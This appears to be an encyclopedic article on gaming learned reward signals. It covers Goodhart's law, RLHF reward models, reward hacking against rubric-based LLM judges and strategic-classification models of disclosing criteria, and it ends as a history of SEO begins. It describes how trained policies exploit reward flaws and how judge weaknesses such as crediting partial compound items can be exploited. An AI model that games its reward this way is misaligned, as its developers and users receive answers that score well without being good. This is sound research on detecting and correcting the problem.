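# Gaming of learned reward signals whose criteria are partly known

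## What it means to game a learned reward signal

A learned reward signal is a score from a model trained on examples, used to determine what ranks high, wins approval or gets reinforced. Search engines use such scores to order web pages. AI companies use them to train chatbots. One model scores a chatbot's answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score high. In both cases the score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as how useful a page or an answer is to its reader.

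The criteria of a learned reward signal are whatever moves the score. These can be stated rules or unintended preferences, such as extra points for long answers. A writer, a company or an AI model that learns some of the criteria can game the signal by raising its score without raising the quality that the score stands for. When an AI model does this in training or during a scored task, researchers call it reward hacking. Raising the score and the quality together is improvement. Much of the difficulty in the subject arises because gaming and improvement both raise the score.

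### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reports that in 1970 the economists Goodhart and Crockett examined whether the quantity of money predicted movements in output and prices, and that their first results suggested quite a stable relationship. Central banks then began to set targets for money to control inflation. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog and apparently written by Charles Goodhart, reports that each country tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past link to incomes. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

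The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper for the proceedings of its July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account describes this as a humorous aside based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

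That sentence covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and keeps the cases in which M is high.

In the regressional variant, the score M equals the goal G plus random noise. Cases with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have positive noise, so their G is usually lower than their M suggests. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case that scores ten points above average has an expected G only five points above average. This happens with any inexact measure, but it does little harm in the simple case, since a higher score still means a better case in expectation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and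 finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that large errors are more common, the top scores are mostly due to huge errors, and among them score and goal are negatively correlated.

The extremal variant arises when people learn how M relates to G over an ordinary range, then select for values of M far outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The causal variant occurs only when someone intervenes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. Informative answers may be longer, so length can correlate with quality, but padding an answer adds no information.

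In the adversarial variant, a second party with different goals knows the metric and acts on that knowledge. Suppose the regulator's metric is its goal plus an unrelated quantity X. An agent who knows this can favour cases in which a high X coincides with what the agent wants, so the regulator serves the agent when it selects on the metric. The regulator can also create the problem by paying for the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

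Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, so they occur even when nobody outside knows the metric. Opacity, or hiding the criteria from those under evaluation, therefore cannot prevent or reduce them. It can only make adaptation slower or less precise.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, all written before anyone was writing for the score. Eighty of the good answers end with a summary, and so do 20 of the bad ones. Of the 100 answers with a summary, 80 are good, so someone who picks one of them from this finished set has an 80% chance of getting a good answer. Selecting more strictly on the same feature does not change those odds.

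Now the writers find out that summaries are rewarded. Adding one takes a minute and is just as easy for a bad answer as for a good one. If half of the 80 bad answers without a summary gain one and the good answers stay as they were, 140 answers have a summary and 80 of them (57%) are good. Once every writer adds one, all 200 answers have a summary and 100 of them are good. That 50% is the same as the share of good answers overall, so a summary no longer helps a reader tell good answers from bad ones.

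No answer became worse, but the change hurt anyone who relied on the feature to tell good answers from bad. The 20 good answers that originally lacked a summary gained, because the summary-based score had undervalued them. The example assumes that a summary doesn't help the reader. If it makes an answer easier to use, part of the change is an improvement. Strategic classification, a branch of theory, studies whether a scorer should reveal its rule when people can adapt to it in this way.

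### From preferences to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a chatbot on human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

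The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number r. Training ties these numbers to the human choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

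When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. When one leads by two points, its chance is 88%. For each pair in the data, training computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice, and adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower.

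This calculation takes no account of quality. If each good answer in the pile of 200 is paired with a bad one, only the good answer has a summary in 64% of pairs, and only the bad one does in 4%. If annotators always choose the good answer, the one with the summary wins 16 times out of 17 when only one has a summary. A reward model that could see no other feature would fit the data best by adding about 2.8 points for a summary, the natural logarithm of 16. Real reward models see the whole text and can learn much better features, but the penalty does not distinguish what makes an answer good from what merely accompanies good answers.

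*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways a learned reward can come to favour a bad pattern. Annotators may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as marking every long paragraph as effective. The data may happen to link an irrelevant feature with quality, as in the summary example. Or the data may contain no examples of some kind of text, so the scores for such text are more or less arbitrary.

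### How training finds what scores high

The last step is large-scale trial and error. The policy (the model being trained) generates answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from those of the starting model. This restrains the search, but the size of the penalty is hard to set.

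Pang and colleagues trained a policy to complete partly filled Sudoku grids, a small task where success can be checked exactly. They first trained a reward model on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid, in which they had planted 500 invalid grids labelled "valid". These 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in the digit 7. The reward model correctly classified 99.3% of new grids from the same source. They then trained the policy against it. Soon around 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and the average reward exceeded 0.8 out of 1, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted errors, had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

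The researchers put the flaw there themselves and used very small models, so the experiment does not show how often real rewards contain such flaws. It does show that accuracy on a test set offers little protection against them. A rare fault hardly affects an average over ordinary grids, but reinforcement learning moves the policy to wherever the reward is highest, even if that is far from ordinary grids. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward does not match the intended goal.

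### Rubrics and LLM judges

Many developers now replace or supplement the single preference score with something easier to interpret. One option is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer and derives a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes training both generative and conventional reward models. Another option is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score answers, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

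In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to score an answer against a rubric. The score is the total weight of the desirable items the answer satisfies and the undesirable items it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items, with negative weights counted as positive. Suppose a rubric assigns 5 to naming the right diagnosis, 3 to advising a follow-up visit and −2 to recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that gets the diagnosis right, omits the visit and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

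A rubric states the intended criteria, but the criteria actually applied still depend on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides rubric items into two kinds. A program can check the first kind by extracting something from the answer and matching it to a known target. Only a language model can decide the second, "fuzzy" kind, such as whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the reference, and these items can be misjudged. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly credited the answer in 10.3% of its decisions on medical items and 19.8% on science items. The rates for the larger GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8% and 5.5%.

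Some criteria are easier to satisfy than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 instruction-following prompts in which the largest gains came on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. A rising total score can therefore overstate how much the substance of the answers has improved. Larger gains on style and format are not gaming in themselves, since the prompts may well have asked for a certain format.

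### How the criteria become known

Disclosure covers every way someone can learn the criteria. The most obvious is publication. *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, released its medical and scientific rubric sets for public use. A leak has the same effect without the owner's consent. People can also probe the signal by submitting many versions of an answer, changing one thing at a time and watching the score. If the score is hidden too, they can still infer something about the criteria from outcomes, as when a site owner compares the pages that rank first with those that rank fiftieth. Training text is a route specific to AI. If the text a language model learns from includes papers or forum posts about how developers score models, the model may start training on the reward signal with some knowledge of the scoring.

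Someone who wants to game a learned reward signal may find probing it more useful than reading its published rubric. Probing reveals whatever actually affects the score, including things the rubric's writers didn't intend.

It also matters who learns the criteria. People and firms under evaluation have an obvious reason to use what they know. A critic, a person or program that examines answers or the signal itself and reports faults, needs the same knowledge to find those faults. A model in training can exploit the criteria without knowing them. The Sudoku policy had no knowledge of the digit 7 in any ordinary sense, but the updates led it to produce sevens because sevens were rewarded. In that respect, reinforcement learning is a form of probing that requires no intent. A model that has read about the reward, or finds a description of it in its instructions, could go further and work out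 what would score well before trying anything. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial manipulation aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for it, and cautioned that its results might not hold once models were. Models have become far more capable since then.

Reporting a judge's faults also shows people how to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited an item that all three stronger models rejected, and sorted them by cause. In 36.0%, the item had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in the remaining 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. Developers can use these findings to split compound items in two and require the judge to quote the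 passage it relies on, but someone who wants a high score can use them to write only the easier half of each compound item and stay on topic for the rest.

The list is about equally useful to people who want to fix the signal and people who want to exploit it. Which group benefits more depends on how quickly each can act and how widely its actions take effect. A corrective update, which changes the signal to remove the advantage of a known form of gaming, may require new labels, new training and tests for side effects, while an exploit may require editing only one paragraph. But one update can end the advantage for everybody at once. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of causes behind the errors of a weak judge and a strong one, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. If this holds more widely, both groups will be able to learn something about other judges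 from a fault published about one.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Since the score rises in both cases, researchers need a reference score from a stronger, independent judge that plays no part in the training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the two scores came from the judge used in training. The researchers then measured what share, by weight, of the items that the policy had newly begun to get credit for all three panel models rejected. At the start of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share was 39%. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% throughout. Most of the new credits in those cases were accepted by at least one panel model, so gaming and improvement occurred in the same run.

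A reference score can miss the same flaws as the reward signal it is used to check. Even when the policy had been trained with the better judge, strong judges preferred it to the original model if they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original if they graded without it. The policy had improved mainly in completeness, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. A panel that used only the rubric would have recorded this as progress. The panel can also misjudge quality without the rubric, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

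Evidence about gaming depends heavily on what the investigator could compare the score with and on who controlled the disclosure. Mathematical models give exact answers about when revealing a rule helps or hurts, under assumptions about costs and motives that must be checked separately. Web search provides decades of evidence of adaptation with real money at stake, but search companies changed many things at once, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any single disclosure. Experiments with people can isolate that effect by telling only one group the rule, though they are usually short and offer small rewards. A successful attack on an AI judge proves that a response can score highly without being good, but not how often anyone will look for such a response. In training experiments, researchers can control what the model knows and measure the result against a reference score, although they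 often plant the flaw in the reward signal themselves. Deployed AI systems show what happens without planted flaws, but the record includes only the gaming that somebody noticed. Trials of corrections can establish whether an update restores the link between score and quality for the forms of gaming tested, but a policy or person that keeps adapting may find another form.

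## Models of when hiding the criteria helps and when it backfires

Adding a summary took only a minute in the earlier example. If it had taken a week, most writers of bad answers would not have bothered. Strategic classification models this trade-off between effort and benefit. The field's standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from the 2015 definition.

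Their opening example is school admission. Studies have found that pupils do better when their parents own many books, so a school could use the number of books to predict success. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

The model has two players, a Jury that classifies applications and a Contestant who represents all the applicants. The Jury first publishes a rule f that assigns every possible application x either +1 (pass) or −1 (fail). The Contestant sees the rule and may then change the application from x to y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), so turning a fail into a pass is worth 2. An applicant who would already pass changes nothing. An applicant who would fail finds the passing application with the lowest cost and switches to it if that cost is below 2.

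The Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision matches the true label of the original application. Every change to the application is therefore gaming by assumption. For example, buying books does not make a child a better pupil. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys a separate branch of the field in which some features are causal. A student who studies more to pass an exam also becomes a better student, and a scorer should encourage that.

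Because the Jury commits to its rule first, it can work out how applicants will respond to each possible rule and pick the rule that does best after they respond. How hard this is depends on the costs. If the cost of a change is the price of the new application minus the price of the old one, as with buying 50 extra books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best rule as the Jury likes. They prove that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the algorithm on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how much revenue each change would cost a spammer. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming and the cost model was substantially wrong.

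Hardt and colleagues assume that the scoring rule is public, partly because they doubt that a scorer can keep it secret. They allow, however, that the analysis may show that secrecy is necessary for some problems.

### A cut-off example

Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Passing instead of failing raises an applicant's payoff by 2, as in the model, and raising a score lowers it by 10 per unit. An applicant can therefore benefit from raising their score by up to 0.2 if that lets them pass.

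The obvious cut-off is 0.5. If the scorer publishes it, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5 and passes, so the rule wrongly admits 20% of all applicants. If the cut-off stays secret and nobody moves, there are no errors.

A scorer who expects gaming can instead set the cut-off at 0.7 and publish it. Qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 move up and pass. Unqualified applicants cannot move that far, so the rule again makes no errors. But suppose the scorer keeps the 0.7 cut-off secret and applicants come to believe it is 0.6. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 move to 0.6 and fail. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 think they already pass, stay where they are, and also fail. The rule now wrongly rejects 20% of all applicants.

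| What applicants believe | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| They know the cut-off | 20% wrongly admitted | No errors |
| They have no idea and stay put | No errors | 20% wrongly rejected |
| Their guess is 0.1 too low | No errors | 20% wrongly rejected |
| Their guess is 0.1 too high | 10% wrongly admitted | 10% wrongly rejected |

The scorer can avoid all errors with either a secret cut-off of 0.5 or a public one of 0.7. The secret cut-off fails if it leaks, and the public one fails if the scorer has misjudged what it costs applicants to raise their scores. If the cost is actually 5 per unit, applicants can raise their scores by 0.4, and the public cut-off wrongly admits everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5.

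The public cut-off also burdens qualified people. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 spend 1 on average to get a pass that is worth 2 to them, and those just above 0.5 spend nearly 2. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) describes how methods that protect the scorer generally make the decision boundary more conservative, which raises the bar for people who were already qualified.

### The price of opacity

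Secret rules seldom leave people with no idea at all. In Germany, a data donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the secret algorithm of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, who mention this case, study what happens when applicants respond to a guess. They write f for the true rule and f̂ for the guess, and define the price of opacity as

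err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the scorer's error rate when applicants respond to their guess of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the true rule. A positive difference means that the scorer would have made fewer errors by publishing the rule. In the example, hiding a 0.7 cut-off from people who believe it is 0.6 raises the error rate by 20 percentage points.

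Even a good guess often does substantial harm. Ghalme and colleagues call the applicants whom f and f̂ would classify differently before anyone moves the disagreement set. Here, that is everyone between 0.6 and 0.7, or 10% of the population. The enlargement set is the applicants whose final result differs because they responded to the guess instead of the real rule. It runs from 0.5 to 0.7, or 20%. If applicants guess 0.69, the disagreement set shrinks to 1% but the enlargement set remains at 20%, because people who raise their scores go only as far as they think they must and so stop at 0.69, just below the real cut-off. A guess of 0.71 does far less harm. Everyone from 0.51 upwards then clears the real cut-off, and the guess harms only the 1% between 0.5 and 0.51, who decide that 0.71 is too far away to be worth reaching.

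Everyone in the enlargement set passes under disclosure and fails under opacity. Opacity therefore adds an error for each qualified applicant in the set and removes one for each unqualified applicant who would have got in by gaming. It cannot remove more errors than the disclosed rule makes, so the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the disclosed rule's error rate. With a robust rule that makes almost no errors, even a small enlargement set makes the price positive. With the naive cut-off of 0.5, the condition fails, and the price is negative if applicants guess 0.4, because secrecy then removes all the errors that disclosure would have caused.

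In a simulation, Ghalme and colleagues drew scores from a standard normal distribution, treated everyone above 0 as qualified and let applicants raise their scores by up to 2. About 48% of the population scores between 0 and 2, and all of them must move up to pass a robust cut-off near 2. Each applicant guessed the cut-off from a random sample of other people's scores and results. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when applicants had only a handful of observations. It levelled off at about 30 points once they had about 100, although their guesses had become nearly exact well before that.

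The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, with six features that a borrower could change, such as available credit. Hiding the criteria raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have been approved under disclosure were denied. Applicants who were badly connected in the platform's social network did worst. One would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been denied, so she guessed the criteria wrongly, altered her application and was denied. The researchers simulated these responses and took their labels from the platform's risk scores, not from repayments, so the figures are evidence about the mechanism on realistic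 data but not about whether real borrowers behave this way.

These results are evidence against only one policy, raising the bar as if everyone knew the rule and then hiding the rule. A scorer who does this demands extra effort from qualified people without telling them how much. The price of opacity compares the same rule with and without disclosure, but a scorer confident of secrecy would choose a different rule. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a naive, secret rule can sometimes beat the best public one. They also show that the difficulty comes from the scorer not knowing what rule applicants will guess, and that a scorer who could predict the guess could learn a good secret rule in much the same way as a good public one.

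The damage also depends on applicants trusting their guess completely. Someone who guesses 0.69 but knows this may be a little low could aim for 0.72. If everyone added that margin, only the 2% between 0.5 and 0.52 would fail.

### Releasing part of the rule

A scorer can also reveal only part of what it knows about its rule. A technology company might tell candidates that its interview will cover lists and binary trees, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving all applicants the same prior, a probability for each rule the scorer might be using. The true rule must be among these possibilities. The scorer then announces a smaller set of rules that contains the true rule. Applicants discard the rest and choose the change that maximises their expected gain.

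With a single score and evenly spread beliefs, the result depends on the width of the announced range. In the cut-off example, the critical width is 0.2, the furthest an applicant would move to be certain of passing. Suppose the real cut-off is 0.5 and applicants know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.65. Moving up by 0.05 raises an applicant's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.4, but the applicant loses 0.5 by moving. Nobody moves, so nobody gets a wrong result. However, an announcement can only narrow beliefs, so this works only if applicants were at least that uncertain to begin with.

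If the scorer gives a range for the cut-off that is narrower than 0.2, applicants who raise their scores at all raise them to the top of the range, where they are sure to pass. This can help a scorer whose cut-off is too low. For example, publishing a cut-off of 0.6 would admit the unqualified 10% of applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.5. If the scorer says only that the cut-off is between 0.55 and 0.7, applicants have to reach 0.7 to be sure of passing. Only qualified applicants can do that, so the scorer no longer makes errors.

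One of Cohen and colleagues' examples relies on applicants having mostly wrong beliefs about the cut-off. Scores run from 0 to 2, applicants at 1.9 or above are qualified, and moving up by as much as 1 is worth the effort if it guarantees acceptance. The best public cut-off is 2, but it lets in everyone between 1 and 1.9, so 45% of decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90% chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 would then raise their expected chance of acceptance by only ten percentage points, so only those above 1.9 find it worthwhile to move up to 2. If the scorer keeps the cut-off at 2 and leaves these beliefs alone, it makes no errors. But everyone between 0.9 and 1.8 makes the effort to reach 1.8 and is then rejected. Applicants would probably not keep this belief after many such rounds.

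When the cut-off is at least as strict as the true standard, full disclosure always minimises the share of qualified applicants whom the scorer rejects, whatever the shared beliefs. Under the same conditions, revealing nothing never admits more unqualified applicants than revealing everything, though a partial release sometimes admits fewer than either. A scorer who mainly fears wrongful rejections therefore has a clear reason to publish the criteria. For one who mainly fears wrongful admissions, the best choice depends on the details and may be hard to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary beliefs, finding the best set to announce is computationally intractable, even with only one score.

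### When applicants study past rules

Applicants may also learn from earlier rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a scorer who meets applicants one at a time and can change the rule after each. Applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a factor between 0 and 1. As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, applicants go from considering almost only the latest rule to weighing the whole history almost equally.

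Shao and colleagues compare the guaranteed upper bound on a scorer's mistakes when the rule is hidden and when it is disclosed. Hiding the rule can multiply this bound by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. This happens because applicants keep responding to old rules until the new one dominates their memory. Until then, the scorer keeps misclassifying them, even though it may have discovered the right rule after a single mistake.

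Hiding the rule can also make rejections less informative to the scorer. If the rule is public, applicants who cannot pass have no reason to change anything, so the scorer sees their original features. If the rule is hidden, applicants have to guess, and they may change their features and still fail. The scorer then cannot tell what their original features were, and the guarantee can worsen by a further factor equal to the largest number of starting points that can lead to the same application. The same loss occurs under a public rule if applicants who cannot pass change their features arbitrarily.

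These are worst-case guarantees. They assume that an adversary picks the order of applicants, that the scorer does not randomise, and that some rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. The model also gives each applicant a fixed set of changes to choose from, all of them free. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of secrecy in the cut-off example, where uncertain applicants made no change because it was not worth the money. The results give good reason to expect trouble when a secret rule keeps changing and people can adapt to it cheaply, but they are less informative about a stable secret rule that is expensive to adapt to.

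### Making the score matter less

Raising the cut-off solves the problem in the cut-off example because every applicant can move up by the same amount. Suppose instead that half of them can move up by 0.1 and half by 0.3, and the scorer cannot tell which is which. With a public cut-off of 0.7, qualified people between 0.5 and 0.6 fail if they can move only 0.1, and unqualified people between 0.4 and 0.5 pass if they can move 0.3. This makes 10% of decisions wrong, and no other public cut-off does better.

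Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build their model on such differences. Each agent has a natural action η, which is what the scorer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ (here a personal trait, unrelated to the memory factor above). In web search, η would be how relevant a page really is, and γ would reflect how cheaply or willingly its owner optimises it for search engines. The scorer sees only x and assigns y = βx + β₀, trying to get y as close to η as possible. Agents know the rule and respond to the weight β:

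x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. A higher weight makes everyone game more, but by different amounts, so x says less about η.

A naive scorer estimates the weight β from data collected before anyone was gaming and might get 1. People adapt, the scorer estimates β again from the new data, and this repeats until the process eventually settles, if it does. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration it settles at 0.7, the best weight for the data people produce in response to a weight of 0.7. They prove that the scorer can do better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6. Once people have responded to 0.6, a new estimate from the data will be something like 0.75, but the scorer has to keep using 0.6.

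A simple case reproduces these figures. If η has a variance of 1, gaming ability is unrelated to it, and m² times the variance of γ is 0.875, the scorer's average squared error is

(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first part of the error comes from making too little use of honest differences, and the second from differences in gaming. A weight of 1 gives an error of 0.875, hardly better than the error of 1 from ignoring x. The settled weight of 0.7 gives 0.30, and the committed weight of 0.6 gives 0.27. Adapting to gaming at all therefore brings most of the improvement, and commitment adds a modest amount. A small reduction from the settled weight immediately reduces gaming and barely lowers accuracy, because the settled weight was already the best one for the existing data.

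Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose to rivals that use them fully. A market therefore tends towards the settled weight. Frankel and Kartik present the model as stylised. It counts all effort as gaming and ignores the burden of that effort on people. They note that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have tested an estimator based on similar ideas in a field experiment in Kenya.

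Randomness can soften a pass-or-fail rule in a similar way. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019) for the argument that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on manipulation. In the example with unequal reach, suppose the scorer publishes a rule under which the chance of passing rises evenly from zero at a score of 0.35 to certainty at 0.65. Each extra 0.01 then raises the chance of passing by about 3.3 percentage points, which is worth 0.067. The better movers would have to spend exactly that to gain the extra 0.01, and the others three times as much, so nobody gains by moving. The rule gives the wrong result to 7.5% of applicants, compared with 10% for the best fixed cut-off, and nobody spends anything on gaming. However, two applicants with identical scores can get different results, which many institutions would find hard to defend.

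### Deliberate vagueness

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make the strongest case for opacity among these papers. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier for him. If he also knows how much each task pays, he can concentrate on the easier one. An opaque scheme reduces this gaming by leaving him uncertain about which task will earn more, but it also exposes him to risk. In the working paper of the same title, Meyer, Ederer and Holden find that the worker bears more risk per unit of total effort. The published paper still identifies settings where opaque schemes beat transparent ones and eliminate all the losses caused by the worker's private knowledge.

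The argument depends on the worker disliking risk. Suppose he has ten hours to spend on two tasks, each hour earns one point on the task he works on, and a coin toss decides which task will count. He can spend all ten hours on one task and get either ten points or none, or spend five on each and get five points for certain. The average is five either way, so a cautious worker divides his time. A worker who cares only about the average has no reason to divide it, and if one task is even slightly easier, he will spend all ten hours on that one.

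Ederer's model and Ghalme and colleagues' model reach seemingly opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what people believe and what the scorer wants. Ghalme's applicants are confident in a slightly wrong guess, so they fall just short of a threshold they think they have reached. Ederer's worker knows he is uncertain, so he hedges. Ghalme's scorer wants to sort people by what they already were, and any effort they make is wasted. Ederer's employer wants the effort itself, as long as it goes to both tasks. Podimata reports that many researchers now model people with partial information about a rule but that no single model has become standard, which is unsurprising given how much the results depend on these assumptions.

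### What carries over to a policy in training

People who tune a web page for a search engine or an answer for an AI judge fit these models fairly well, because they choose what to submit, spend effort or money on it, and have beliefs about the criteria. A policy trained by reinforcement learning fits less well, mainly because it gets a score for every answer it produces.

Hiding the criteria can keep applicants from gaming them if the applicants have no idea what to aim for. A developer cannot get this result by withholding the rubric from a policy, because training on the reward moves the policy toward whatever scores well, as it did with the digit 7 in the Sudoku experiment.

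The harm from a near miss should fade for the same reason. In the model, an applicant who stops at 0.69 when the threshold is 0.7 fails and cannot try again. But a policy produces many varied answers to a prompt, and if some of them score 0.71, they earn the reward and the next update makes them more likely. Both the protection and the harm from hiding a criterion are therefore temporary for a policy, whereas they last for one-time applicants. The exception is a criterion that the policy's answers never satisfy by chance, such as a bonus for an unusual phrase. The policy can't discover such a bonus by trial and error, so one that could read about it would have an advantage.

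Raising the bar does not carry over to training. It works on applicants because the scorer only wants to know who was already qualified, and unqualified people find it too hard to fake enough to pass. In training, developers want to change the policy and then use the result, so there is nobody to sort. If they demand more of a feature that is easy to fake, the policy will tend to produce more of it, and that padding will appear in the answers people read. The basic model leaves out the distinction that matters here, which Podimata draws between features that change true quality and features that only accompany it.

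Costs also work differently for a policy. Most of these models assume that the scorer knows what a change costs the people who make it. Writing an extra paragraph costs a policy nothing in itself, but developers can impose a cost through the penalty for diverging from the starting model, a control that a bank or a school lacks. If the cost per unit in the cut-off example doubled to 20, nobody could profitably move by more than 0.1. But the penalty doesn't depend on quality. It is small for padding that the starting model already tended to write, and may be large for a real improvement that the starting model rarely produced.

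Frankel and Kartik's advice to give manipulable data less weight seems to transfer best, because it doesn't depend on the policy having beliefs. It assumes only that rewarding something more produces more of it, and that the amount of gaming varies from case to case. Length is a plausible example, because some prompts leave far more room for padding than others. A developer who repeatedly retrains a reward model on the policy's latest answers is doing roughly what the scorer in their model does as it approaches the settled weight of 0.7. Their result suggests giving features such as length slightly less weight than a fit to the newest data would. The theorem covers linear scoring rules and gaming that rises in proportion to the weight, so it can't determine how much less weight to give them in a language model's reward.

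Deliberate vagueness does much less to prevent gaming under standard reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward and so makes the policy act like the worker who doesn't mind risk. If a developer randomly varies the weights on two criteria from one answer to the next, independently of what the answer says, the policy in effect optimises the reward under the average weights. It can put all its effort into the easier criterion, just as it could with fixed weights. Random variation could still help, for example if the reward rises less than proportionally with each criterion so that balanced answers score better on average, but this would need to be tested in training trials.

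A delay like the one Shao and colleagues describe probably also occurs when a developer replaces the reward model partway through training. The policy's behavior continues to reflect what earlier versions rewarded until enough new updates have changed it. The closest thing to a policy in this theory is an agent that learns by trial, and the paper's discussion of such agents mostly lists difficulties. An agent's options vary from round to round and may be too numerous for the usual performance guarantees to be informative. If agents keep trying inferior options occasionally, the scorer can make infinitely many mistakes even when a perfect rule exists.

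A language model that has read about how developers score answers may begin training with something like the prior beliefs in Cohen and colleagues' model. It then receives a score for everything it tries. None of the models discussed here describes an agent that both starts with beliefs about the scoring rule and learns from every score.

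## Manipulation and correction in web search since the 1990s

Few people look far down a list of search results, so a site that sells goods or advertising earns more when it ranks higher. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of raising a site's rank. Google (2012) distinguishes "white hat" optimisers, who may make a site faster or easier to use, from "black hat" optimisers, who look for shortcuts to rank pages higher than they deserve. This is close to the distinction between improvement and gaming.

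Engineers wrote the early ranking formulas, so the rankings were not learned reward signals in the strict sense. Site owners could still find out what raised the score and produce more of it, and search companies responded with corrective updates.

### Keyword stuffing

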